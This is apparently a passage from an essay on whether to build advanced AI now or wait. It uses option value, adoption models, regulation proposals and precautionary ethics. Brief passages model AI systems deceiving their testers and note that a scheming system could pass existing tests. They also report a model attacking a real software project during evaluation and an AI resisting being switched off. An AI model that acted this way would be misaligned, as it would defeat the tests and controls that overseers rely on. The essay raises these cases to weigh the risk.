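In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a wild area, such as a redwood forest, or develop it. People who preserve the forest can still cut it down if they later find that they need the timber more than they thought, but they can't undo the cutting if they find that they valued the forest more. Arrow and Fisher concluded that a planner should count the lost choice as a cost of development, even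 if she isn't averse to risk. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that keeps other choices open while people learn more. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry similarly showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often.

### An example with even odds

Suppose that AI will bring either a gain of 100 or a loss of 100, with equal probability, and that nobody can reverse a launch. Building it now is worth 0, the same as never building it. Suppose also that waiting a few years costs 10, because people go without AI's benefits in the meantime, but reveals which outcome AI would bring. People will then launch it only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

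0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

Real tests make mistakes. If the wait instead produces a test that is right 80% of the time, the result will be favourable half the time, and AI will then have an 80% chance of bringing the gain. Launching it at that point is worth (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 60, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20.

The table shows how the comparison changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Building now | Waiting, then deciding |
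|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | 0 | 40 |
| Waiting gives a test that is right 80% of the time | 0 | 20 |
| Waiting gives a test that is right 60% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting teaches people nothing | 0 | −10 |
| Waiting reveals the truth but costs 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Waiting reveals the truth, but people could also undo a bad launch after losing 5 | 47.5 | 40 |

In the last row, people should build AI at once, because they would soon learn the truth anyway and could withdraw a harmful system with little loss. If withdrawal involves no loss but sometimes fails, it must work more than 80% of the time for building now to be better than waiting. Nobody can reverse extinction, and a machine able to enslave humanity could presumably stop people from switching it off.

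Waiting is also worth little if AI systems can deceive their testers. If a trustworthy system passes a test 95% of the time and a scheming one passes 90% of the time, launching AI only if it passes is worth (0.5 × 0.95 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.9 × 100) = 2.5, which is less than the 10 lost by waiting. A pause would then be worthwhile only if people used it to develop better tests or safer systems.

### The bad news principle

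In the example, making the good outcome better doesn't strengthen the case for building now over waiting. If the gain is 200 instead of 100, building now is worth 50 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 90, so waiting is still better by 40. If the loss is 200 and the gain stays at 100, building now is worth −50 and waiting is worth 40, so waiting is better by 90.

More generally, let p be the probability of catastrophe, G the gain, L the loss and c the cost of waiting. If waiting reveals the truth, it is better than building now by

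[(1 − p)G − c] − [(1 − p)G − pL] = pL − c.

G drops out because people who wait still get the gain if AI turns out to be safe. Waiting helps them only when the news is bad, since they then avoid a launch they would have regretted. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983), which explained why firms put off building factories when the economy is uncertain. He argued that only possible bad news affects the choice to delay an irreversible investment.

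The possibility of peace doesn't offset the danger of enslavement when people are deciding whether to build AI now or wait, which is a direct problem for the symmetry argument. That possibility does count in the choice between waiting and giving up on AI altogether, because without it there would be nothing to wait for.

The principle holds exactly only in simple cases. An unreliable test may lead people to reject an AI that would have been safe, and they lose more by rejecting it when the gain is large. With the 80% test, waiting is better than building now by 0.4L − 0.1G − 10, so each point of loss counts four times as much as each point of gain. A delay may also lose more when the gain is larger. If it loses a tenth of the good outcome and the odds are even, waiting to learn the truth is better only if the gain is less than ten times the loss.

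### Adopting AI gradually

The example treats building AI as a single decision, but different industries can adopt it at different times. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman asked how fast it should spread. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may strike at an unpredictable time, after which the new technology does more harm than good wherever people use it, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. They have in mind harms such as mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy.

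A planner decides when each sector should switch to a new technology. She maximises expected value, with no extra aversion to risk. Each year without a disaster makes her a little more confident that there won't be one. A sector should switch once its extra output would exceed the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so the least dangerous sectors switch first. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because each time the probability of disaster halves, the planner can accept roughly twice as much potential harm.

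In one numerical example, the probability of disaster starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The harm would be between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology couldn't switch back to the old one. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to introduce the new technology in every sector if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

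Surprisingly, a more promising technology should take longer to spread in this model, for two reasons. First, harm grows along with capability, so a technology that improves faster also becomes more dangerous faster. Second, faster growth makes the distant future count for more. The planner discounts the future by 4% a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times its size today. At 3.8% growth, the multiple is 500. A permanent mistake therefore becomes much more serious, while a few years' delay gives up only a small part of a very valuable future.

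On Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the faster technology starts to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but reaches the most dangerous sectors later. The long waits also depend on their assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it started out 50% better, the formula would give about 29 years for the slower technology and 56 for the faster one. The model also doesn't work when growth exceeds the discount rate, because the value of the future becomes infinite, so it can't be used with the 10% growth that Jones assumed for advanced AI.

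These limits make the exact dates unreliable, but the argument for adopting the technology gradually requires only some risk that adoption can't be reversed and some prospect of learning more. Acemoglu and Lensman add that companies left to themselves will probably adopt it too fast, since they bear only part of the harm. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman suggest is to let low-risk sectors choose freely and make the most dangerous ones wait until the technology has proved safer.

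### Learning by using AI

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses AI. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Gans (2024) considers what happens if people can learn about it only by using AI. Some harms seem to be like this. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a laboratory and change how people treat each other only after millions have used it for years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn".

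Gans's model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 100 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 200 in each. If the probability of harm is 60%, using AI everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 100 − (0.6 × 200) = −20. But by the end of that period, people know whether AI is harmful. If they can withdraw it when it is, the second period has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40, for a total of 20. In that case, they should use AI in the first period despite the expected loss, because what they learn is worth more than the loss.

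If they can't withdraw AI, using it everywhere would have an expected value of −40, so they should refuse. At even odds, however, the best choice is to start at half scale, which is worth 12.5 with the numbers above, while using AI everywhere and never using it are both worth 0. Gans assumes that wider use makes people more likely to notice harm, so at half scale they have a 50% chance of noticing it if it exists. If they notice it, they can at least stop AI from spreading further.

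The next table gives Gans's general results relative to a world where people can't learn about the harm. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and some pessimists should speed up |
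| Without using it | No change | Optimists should slow down |

Gans is right that a delay may teach people very little about some harms, and his half-scale launch is a sensible way to handle a technology whose harm grows with the number of people using it. But he is mainly concerned with familiar problems such as lost jobs and misinformation. A superintelligence might do great damage even in limited use. If a single system could seize power, restricting it to a tenth of the economy would not reduce the damage to a tenth, and people who discovered the danger by using the system would discover it too late. They need ways to learn about that danger without putting the system in a position to do the damage.

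### Testing before release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-step rule meant to work when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. The regulator first either lets the developer release an AI system to everyone or requires a test on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal harm but exposes more people to it. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

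Economists usually prefer to tax harmful activities, which lets companies decide whether the benefit is worth the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes work badly for AI. If the government charges developers for harm after it happens, an optimistic developer expects to pay very little and releases the system anyway. Such a charge is also useless against extinction, since nobody would be left to collect it. If the government taxes developers in advance instead, it has to charge optimists more, and developers will then pretend to be more worried than they are. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

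In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations. Guerreiro and colleagues regard this as a case of a company holding back a product to test its risks to society. When they first presented the idea of such tests, many people doubted that companies would ever run them.

Guerreiro and colleagues give a much simpler rule for irreversible releases. The regulator should allow a system if its expected benefits are at least as large as its expected harms, and forbid it otherwise, so at exactly even odds she would allow it. This rule leaves out the value of waiting because they represent an irreversible release by giving no weight to the second period, so there is no later decision for a test to inform. A regulator who could learn something useful before anyone released the system would be back in the earlier example, where waiting is worth 20 or 40.

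She would still have to run the tests safely. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, the model attacked a real software project. With a far more capable system, the irreversible step might come during testing, or earlier, when the developer first lets the system work inside the company.

### What people lose by waiting

Delay can also do irreversible harm. Bostrom stresses that people die every day, and a cure that arrives next year can't save them. Too much caution about other technologies has also led to deaths. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because it kept countries from replacing dirtier fuels.

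The argument for waiting can include these losses by raising the estimated harm from delay. In the example, waiting for the truth stops being worthwhile once that harm exceeds 50, and waiting for the 80% test stops being worthwhile at 30. People who care mainly about those alive today will put the harm higher than people who also care about later generations. The deaths a delay causes are terrible, but humanity can still build AI afterwards, whereas extinction takes away every later choice.

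While one country waits, a rival might launch AI without waiting for any evidence. If the rival faces the same even odds, waiting for the truth is still better than building now unless the chance of such a launch is above 80%. If the rival is so careless that it has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, that limit falls to 40%, or to 25% with the 80% test. A country with good reason to fear a reckless rival may therefore do better to build first, even though it would prefer that everyone waited.

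The rival also has reasons to wait. If a catastrophe would harm everyone and a good outcome would benefit everyone, both countries do best when both wait. In the example where waiting reveals the truth, a country that trusts its rival to wait would gain by going ahead only if being first gave it a private advantage worth more than 40. Some governments may believe that it would. The case for waiting is therefore partly a case for agreements that each side can check, and for sharing the benefits so that winning the race matters less.

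A defender of the symmetry argument could also point out that a good outcome might be permanent. Lasting peace would be worth more than a truce, but that extra value is already included in the sum as part of the gain. Permanence gives people a reason to hurry only if the chance of peace might disappear. People who launch AI and get lasting peace would not want to undo it, so they lose nothing by being unable to.

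The opportunity to build AI might disappear if a temporary ban became permanent, or if a war destroyed the industries needed to build it. In the example, waiting for the truth is better than building now unless the chance of permanently losing the opportunity is more than 80%. With the 80% test, the limit is about 67%. Both figures assume that losing the opportunity leaves people no worse off than if they had never built AI. The limits would be lower if AI could have prevented a war that would kill billions of people.

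### Laws that keep options open

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, come close to accepting the first half of the symmetry argument. They see no scientifically certain way to tell whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and they doubt that the risks are "more infinite" than the benefits. But they don't conclude that governments should be neutral. Because AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they think governments should spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate it, while avoiding strict rules for now.

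Much of this preparation consists of learning. Winter and Bullock want developers to report on their most advanced systems and the law to protect employees who reveal dangers. Governments should develop the ability to test systems before release and should share what they learn with close allies. They should also write definitions that regulators can update quickly, because a law that describes today's technology may soon be out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

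Winter and Bullock argue that these measures would cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. With so much at stake, they think a measure would be worth funding even if there was a 95% chance of wasting the money. That is persuasive for measures whose only cost is money. It is less clear that the whole plan keeps the most important option open. Better tests help a society decide whether to launch AI, but they are no use if a developer launches it before the regulator is ready. In the example, Winter and Bullock would pay for the test without making anyone wait for the result. They accept that governments may have to impose strict rules if dangerous systems are imminent, and warn that building a competent regulator takes years.

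Gans suggests that funding research on several AI designs would also keep options open. Military needs shaped early nuclear reactors more than safety or efficiency did, and switching to other designs later was difficult. If one kind of AI turns out to be harmful, a regulator can withdraw it much more easily when people have something else to use.

Several proposals in the US Congress would give the government more power to make developers wait. One is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published an outline in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety plans, incident reports, and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stricter rules. Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes", which is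 close to what Winter and Bullock recommend.

An emergency power is less useful against a catastrophe that gives no warning than against a danger people can see coming and still stop. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a later draft of the SAFE AI Act with the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator that tests advanced AI and can block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Guerreiro and colleagues suggest. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, which could give people more time to learn between generations of systems. But none of these bills is law yet, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

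Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress could later repeal a ban, so it would keep options open in a way that extinction would not. Winter and Bullock object that regulations are often harder to change than people expect. That is a good reason to give a ban an expiry date, or to state in advance what evidence would end it.

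## Moral rules that put avoiding harm first

The case for waiting still rests on expected value, so people who think nobody can put numbers on AI's outcomes may reject it. Some moral rules put avoiding the worst harms first and don't require calculating expected value. If one of these rules is right, people shouldn't be neutral about building advanced AI, even if the good and bad outcomes balance exactly.

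### Better safe than sorry

Regulators were slow to act against asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was too late to prevent a great deal of harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives such cases as one of the main reasons for proposing the precautionary principle, or, in everyday language, "better safe than sorry".

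Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. The same rule for AI would defeat little more than the argument that nobody should pay for safety research until someone proves that AI is dangerous. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that a company can take no precautions and still obey the Rio version, as long as it doesn't give scientific uncertainty as its excuse.

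The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls weak versions of the principle a truism, though a useful one. They are useful because some people do demand certainty: nearly a fifth of Americans had told pollsters that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. A believer in the symmetry argument can accept the weak version without changing her mind, because she already accepts without proof that the danger is real and thinks an equal hope of good outcomes offsets it.

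Strong versions are harder for her to accept. In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that people should take precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", even if science has not fully established the causes. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under a rule like this, an AI developer would have to show that its system was safe, and could not point to the prospect of peace instead. As Sunstein remarks, the rule's effect then depends on what the developer has to show. If the developer has to rule out catastrophe, the rule amounts to a ban for now, because a scheming system could pass existing tests.

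The Wingspread statement also leaves open what counts as a precaution. Turner and Hartzell note that people can abstain from a risky activity, make the harm less likely, reduce its size, or arrange to repair it afterwards. Only repair is useless against extinction, since nobody would be left to do it. A ban on superintelligence, research on its goals and a reliable off switch would all count as precautions, but some would be far more burdensome than others.

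The philosopher Daniel Steel defends precaution by looking at its history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that slow responses to new dangers had often led to serious and lasting harm, while the supposed cases of excessive precaution, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, were mostly mild and easy to reverse. This is good evidence that governments tend to act too late, but weaker evidence about a precaution as large as giving up superintelligence. If Winter and Bullock are right about nuclear power, too much caution about a major technology can also kill hundreds of thousands of people.

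### Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed the early version of the precautionary principle that most directly contradicts the symmetry argument. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he held that people should give "greater heed" to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. Under this rule, someone who hears that AI might enslave humanity and that it might bring peace should act mainly on the warning.

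Jonas thought that modern technology had made this rule necessary because its effects build up over time and people's power to change the world has outgrown their ability to foresee the results. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that traditional ethics contained no precedent for actions with such effects. He also thought that nobody may ever gamble humanity's existence.

He did think a leader might be right to risk everything to save people from a supreme evil, but not to win them a supreme good, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. On this view, the promise of a perfect peace could never justify gambling on AI, but an approaching nuclear war conceivably could.

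Jonas expected critics to laugh at prophets of doom whenever disaster failed to arrive. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his reply that people make such prophecies to prevent the disaster, so mocking them for succeeding would be very unjust. His reply is fair to anyone whose warning led people to act, but it also makes a successful warning hard to tell from a false alarm, and people who hear many warnings need some way to choose among them.

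Turner and Hartzell complain that Jonas never explains how much more weight predictions of doom should get. Following his rule when forming beliefs is also dangerous. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm have argued that people who systematically discount evidence of safety will end up with a distorted picture of the world and may do more harm than good. The rule is more defensible if it governs only action. A person can keep believing that the risk from AI is 5% while holding that 5% is too much to impose on humanity for any benefit.

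### Choosing by the worst outcome

Philosophers have often used maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, to define precaution precisely. Suppose that present life is worth 100, a good future with AI 200 and extinction 0, so the possible gain equals the possible loss. People can also wait for a test that reveals the truth, but waiting loses 10 units of value.

| Choice | If AI would go well | If AI would go badly | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
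|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build it now | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Never build it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait for the truth, then decide | 190 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

Maximin favours never building AI, although at even odds building it now would be just as good on average. Maximin would still favour never building it if the good future were worth a million, or if the chance of extinction were one in a million.

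Maximin is a bad rule for ordinary life because it leaves out gains and probabilities. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 depending on the circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first option because its worst result is 6 rather than 5. But if the better circumstances have a probability of 99%, the first option yields an average of 6.99 and the second an average of 14.9. In the AI example, maximin even rules out waiting for the truth, because a person who waits and gets bad news ends up with 90 instead of 100.

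The last column of the table covers a rival rule, minimax regret. A person's regret is the gap between what she gets and what the best choice would have given her in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer it to maximin as a guide to precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

Minimax regret comes closest to defending the symmetry argument without using probabilities. If the only choices are building AI now and never building it, a person's regret over a wrong decision equals the gain she missed or the loss she suffered. When these are equal, the two choices tie under the rule. But waiting limits her regret to 10 in this example, so under this rule she should wait if she can learn something useful.

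### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin by limiting it to certain situations. Gardiner (2004) drew on three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and set out the idea more fully in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). People should use maximin when:

1. they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
2. they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
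3. the other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

He also required that the outcomes be realistic. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example that meets the conditions. A family that can afford the premium doesn't much miss the money, but couldn't bear to lose its home.

Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made for climate change too. Some possible outcomes were catastrophic and their probabilities were unknown, while stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of the world's production. The economist Thomas Schelling estimated that a permanent 2% loss would delay the doubling of Americans' income from 2060 to 2062. Gardiner could plausibly claim that people would care little about so short a delay.

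AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Estimates of the risk vary enormously between groups of people, and even with the wording of the question. The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks people in this position can treat the outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value. Defenders of precaution reply that this commits what the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating the unknown as if it were a casino with known odds. Bognar's proposal also brings back the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how the outcomes are listed. But people aren't completely ignorant about AI. Someone who is sure that the risk is between 2% and 50% has useful information, which she would have to ignore if she followed maximin.

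Extinction and lasting enslavement clearly meet the condition about unacceptable outcomes. But that condition also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. Life without advanced AI is acceptable for a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country, but not for a man with an incurable cancer, who will die of it.

This makes the condition about gains the most contested of the three. People who already live comfortably might well meet it if AI offered only more wealth. In Jones's model, with γ set to 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to at most 7. The condition is harder to meet if AI could cure a fatal disease or add the centuries of health that Bostrom hopes for. The man with cancer cares a great deal about what lies above the guaranteed minimum, because for him it is the difference between living and dying.

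One reply is to adopt Jonathan Aldred's interpretation of the condition, which is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them, however much people want the gain. A mother may badly want a larger house and still refuse to bet her child's life on getting one. This interpretation captures what many people feel about extinction, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because the man with cancer also stands to lose a life. It favours caution only if the end of humanity is worse than a very large number of individual deaths in a way that no number of cures could make up for. People who care about later generations may believe this, but those who care only about people now alive have less reason to.

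A more practical reply is that safer tools may find many of the cures. That would raise the guaranteed minimum and shrink the extra gain from superintelligence. Whether AI meets Gardiner's condition therefore depends partly on how much medicine can achieve without superintelligence, which people can find out without risking extinction.

If AI fails Gardiner's test, that doesn't mean people should abandon caution. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule or formula captures what precaution is, and instead proposes several different practices from navigation. A ship's captain can slow down in fog, post a lookout and keep away from the rocks without first deciding that her voyage meets three conditions.

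### Between maximin and expected value

Lara Buchak's theory of risk lets a person give worse outcomes extra weight without ignoring the better ones. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) adds that when we choose for other people without knowing how they feel about risk, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Governments don't know how future people will feel about risk, so Buchak thinks climate policy should be very cautious.

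Suppose that the most cautious reasonable person weights a good outcome by the square of its probability. With the values in the table, people should then accept an extinction risk of up to 29%, because 0.71² × 200 is about 100. Expected value would allow a risk of up to 50%. If the good future were worth 1,000, the limit under the squared weighting would rise to 68%. Unlike under maximin, the size of the gain still affects how much risk is acceptable, which seems right.

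With the same attitude, the man with cancer should accept a risk of up to 84% if his life without AI is worth only 5 and he thinks only of himself. So even people who are equally and extremely cautious can favor very different policies. Buchak's rule helps when nobody knows people's attitudes, but it doesn't settle whose prospects should count most when people have the same attitude and different prospects.

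In a later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), she argues that a wish to avoid risk is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. If she is right, Gardiner's condition about probabilities matters less than it seems, and people could have good reason to be cautious about AI even if forecasters agreed on the odds.

### Catastrophes on both sides

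Neil Manson's objection to precaution resembles the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. He considers a "catastrophe principle", which requires a precaution whenever there is a mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe. But the precaution could always lead to catastrophe too. AI might enslave humanity, but giving up AI might leave humanity helpless against some danger that only a superintelligence could have stopped. The principle then requires people both not to build AI and to build it.

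The objection works against any rule that applies whenever harm is merely possible, including careless versions of the argument that AI is too dangerous to build. But it doesn't support neutrality, because a rule that forbids both choices gives no guidance and doesn't show that they are equally good.

Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes is meant to answer this kind of objection. To count, a catastrophe needs more support than someone's ability to describe it. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether a threat fits with what scientists already know, whether anything similar has happened before, and how well the supporting theory explains things. Langosco's program learned the wrong goal, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a project outside its test. These cases fall far short of enslavement, but they give the fear some basis. An unspecified danger that only a superintelligence could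 stop has no comparable support.

It is hard to say how much evidence of a threat should be enough to trigger the precautionary principle. Turner and Hartzell point out that if the threshold is too low, every activity counts as a threat. If it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain dangers it was meant to address.

Some of the dangers of doing without AI are also realistic. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war might conceivably end humanity in a world that never built superintelligence. If so, the worst outcome is extinction whichever choice people make, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. To break the tie, people would have to compare, at least roughly, how likely extinction is under each choice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, AI accounts for most of the catastrophic risk if progress is rapid. Those figures favour caution, but the case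 for it then rests on evidence about probabilities rather than on maximin.

Sunstein's objection holds even if we consider only realistic risks. He interprets the strong principle as requiring regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however thin the evidence and however expensive the rules. But regulating and doing nothing both carry risks, so the principle forbids every option, and he calls it "literally paralyzing". For AI, it would forbid a launch because the system might cause harm, and forbid a ban because patients might die without new medicines that AI could help develop.

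Sunstein argues that the principle gives no guidance, and that many people feel guided by it because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. Stories about murderous robots are easy to remember, while deaths from old age are so familiar that few people think of them as a danger. Countries are selective in the same way. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

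Sunstein is right that anyone who argues for caution about AI should count the people delay would harm. His objection is weaker against a principle that covers only the gravest threats. The economist Alan Randall argues that the objection tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Few defenders of precaution accept the first assumption, and studies of past regulation cast doubt on the second. Sunstein has also proposed narrower principles, including one for catastrophes.

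A narrower principle could escape the paralysis by treating extinction as a catastrophe that people must avoid first, and the deaths from delay as terrible but ordinary, because humanity would survive them. But the principle would then not apply to the deaths of about 62 million people a year, and defining catastrophe in a way that excludes them isn't enough to justify that.

### Whether ruin is a different kind of loss

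Taleb, Read and colleagues offer such a defence in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They distinguish ordinary harm, which stays local and leaves people able to recover, from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. A gambler who loses all his money, for example, can't keep playing to win it back. They would use cost-benefit analysis for ordinary harm. If an action could ruin humanity, they would forbid it without such an analysis, even if the benefits were large and very likely.

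Part of their case is that small risks add up. If an action has a one in ten thousand chance of causing ruin, whatever seems to justify doing it once also applies to doing it again. After ten thousand repetitions the chance of ruin is 63%, and after fifty thousand it is above 99%. This is a serious warning to AI companies that plan to release one slightly more dangerous system after another and judge each release separately.

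Taleb and colleagues add that a good safety record shouldn't reassure anyone about the risk of ruin, because evidence of the danger would arrive too late to use. They compare this to the 2008 financial crash. Two decades of calm before it had persuaded people who relied on past data that the system was stable.

The argument about repetition can also count against never building AI. Suppose other dangers carry a 1% risk of extinction every century and a successful superintelligence would end them. Building it once, with a 10% risk of extinction, would leave a 90% chance of lasting survival. Without it, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 90% after about 1,050 years and keep falling. Someone who wants to avoid ruin above all else therefore can't simply refuse every gamble. This is no reason to hurry, though, because a thousand years is a long time to make AI safer or find other protection.

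In the other part of their case, they measure harm by how much people lose and for how long. They count ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, but they take any gain to be finite, so even a tiny chance of ruin outweighs everything else.

The argument that ruin outweighs every benefit because its harm is infinite fails for the same reason as Pascal's wager. If refusing AI also carries some tiny chance of extinction, both choices have infinite expected harm. And if harm is infinite because it lasts forever, a peace that lasted forever would be an infinite gain by the same measure. Subtracting one infinity from the other is undefined, so the argument fails in exactly the case that the symmetry argument describes.

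But Taleb and colleagues' claim that ruin is special doesn't depend on ruin being infinitely bad. They also hold that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the future is lost too. That is very plausible, although Jones's model leaves it out. But a loss can be far more than ten times as bad and still be finite, in which case a small enough chance of it could be worth taking. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves results showing how hard it is to reconcile precaution, as a decision rule, with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. People who want an absolute ban on risking ruin may have to give up such trade-offs altogether.

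In practice they would also have to agree on which risks are genuine. Taleb and colleagues would severely restrict genetically modified crops but not nuclear energy, whose dangers they consider more limited and better understood. Many biologists would dispute their judgement about the crops, and the disagreement shows how much power such a rule gives to whoever decides what could ruin the world.

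### Harm, benefit and consent

Rules about ruin concern how bad an outcome is. A different objection to gambling on AI concerns what people may do to one another.

Suppose a rescuer can save an unconscious woman from drowning only by breaking her arm. Nearly everyone thinks he should do it. Now suppose she is unconscious but in no danger, and he could give her an extraordinary memory by breaking her arm. Most people think he should wait and ask her when she wakes up, even if the memory would be worth more to her than an unbroken arm.

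The philosopher Seana Shiffrin used a pair of cases like this in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). She argued that it can be right to harm someone without her consent to save her from a greater harm, but that it is much harder to justify harming her to give her a "pure benefit", a good that doesn't consist in preventing or removing a harm. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the paper, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, introduces the problem through the example of Jimmy, who could not have been born without his painful condition. If harm means making someone worse off than he would otherwise have been, it is unclear that anyone has harmed Jimmy, because otherwise he wouldn't exist. Shiffrin thinks harm is a bad condition in its own right, not just a lower position on the same scale as benefits.

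If she is right, the symmetry argument is wrong to assume that the two possibilities offset each other, because a benefit can be as large as a harm without cancelling it. In another of her examples, a rich man drops gold from a plane for the people of an island, and one piece breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad of the gold overall, but he still has a complaint against the man who dropped it.

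Someone who launches superintelligence exposes everyone to harm, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. Whether this is more like the rescue or the memory depends on which benefits she has in mind. Unlimited wealth for people who are already comfortable is a pure benefit. A cure for cancer prevents a harm. So does peace if war is coming, but better relations between nations already at peace would be a pure benefit. An extra thousand years of life is hard to classify because it is an enormous bonus but also postpones death.

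Even where AI would prevent harm, the gamble differs from the rescue because some people would bear the risk partly for the benefit of others. The drowning woman whose arm is broken is the one who survives. With AI, a healthy child would run the risk partly so that older people could have a cure. The philosopher Simon Caney makes a similar complaint about climate change, where most of the benefits of taking the risk go to those who take it and much of the danger falls on the poor.

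Shiffrin's claim is difficult to apply partly because a risk of harm isn't yet a harm. Every driver imposes a small risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a society that required their consent would have no cars. But most pedestrians benefit from the traffic that endangers them, the risk to each is small, and an injured pedestrian can claim damages. Nobody could claim damages after human extinction or after a machine had enslaved them.

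Shiffrin's claim also raises a problem about having children, since every life contains some harm and nobody can consent to being born. Shiffrin concludes that parents take on serious obligations by having children, not that people should stop having them. If parents may impose the risks of life without consent, then consent isn't always required. This comparison gives AI developers little support, though, because parents can stay and care for a child whose life goes badly.

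A more general reply is that no policy has everyone's consent. Some people would veto building superintelligence and others would veto banning it, so a society that gave everyone a veto could do neither. Häggström avoids this problem by asking for a solid majority, but the people who are outvoted still haven't consented, and young children and future generations can't vote at all. Surveys of whether the public expects AI to be beneficial don't show that people agree to bear the risk.

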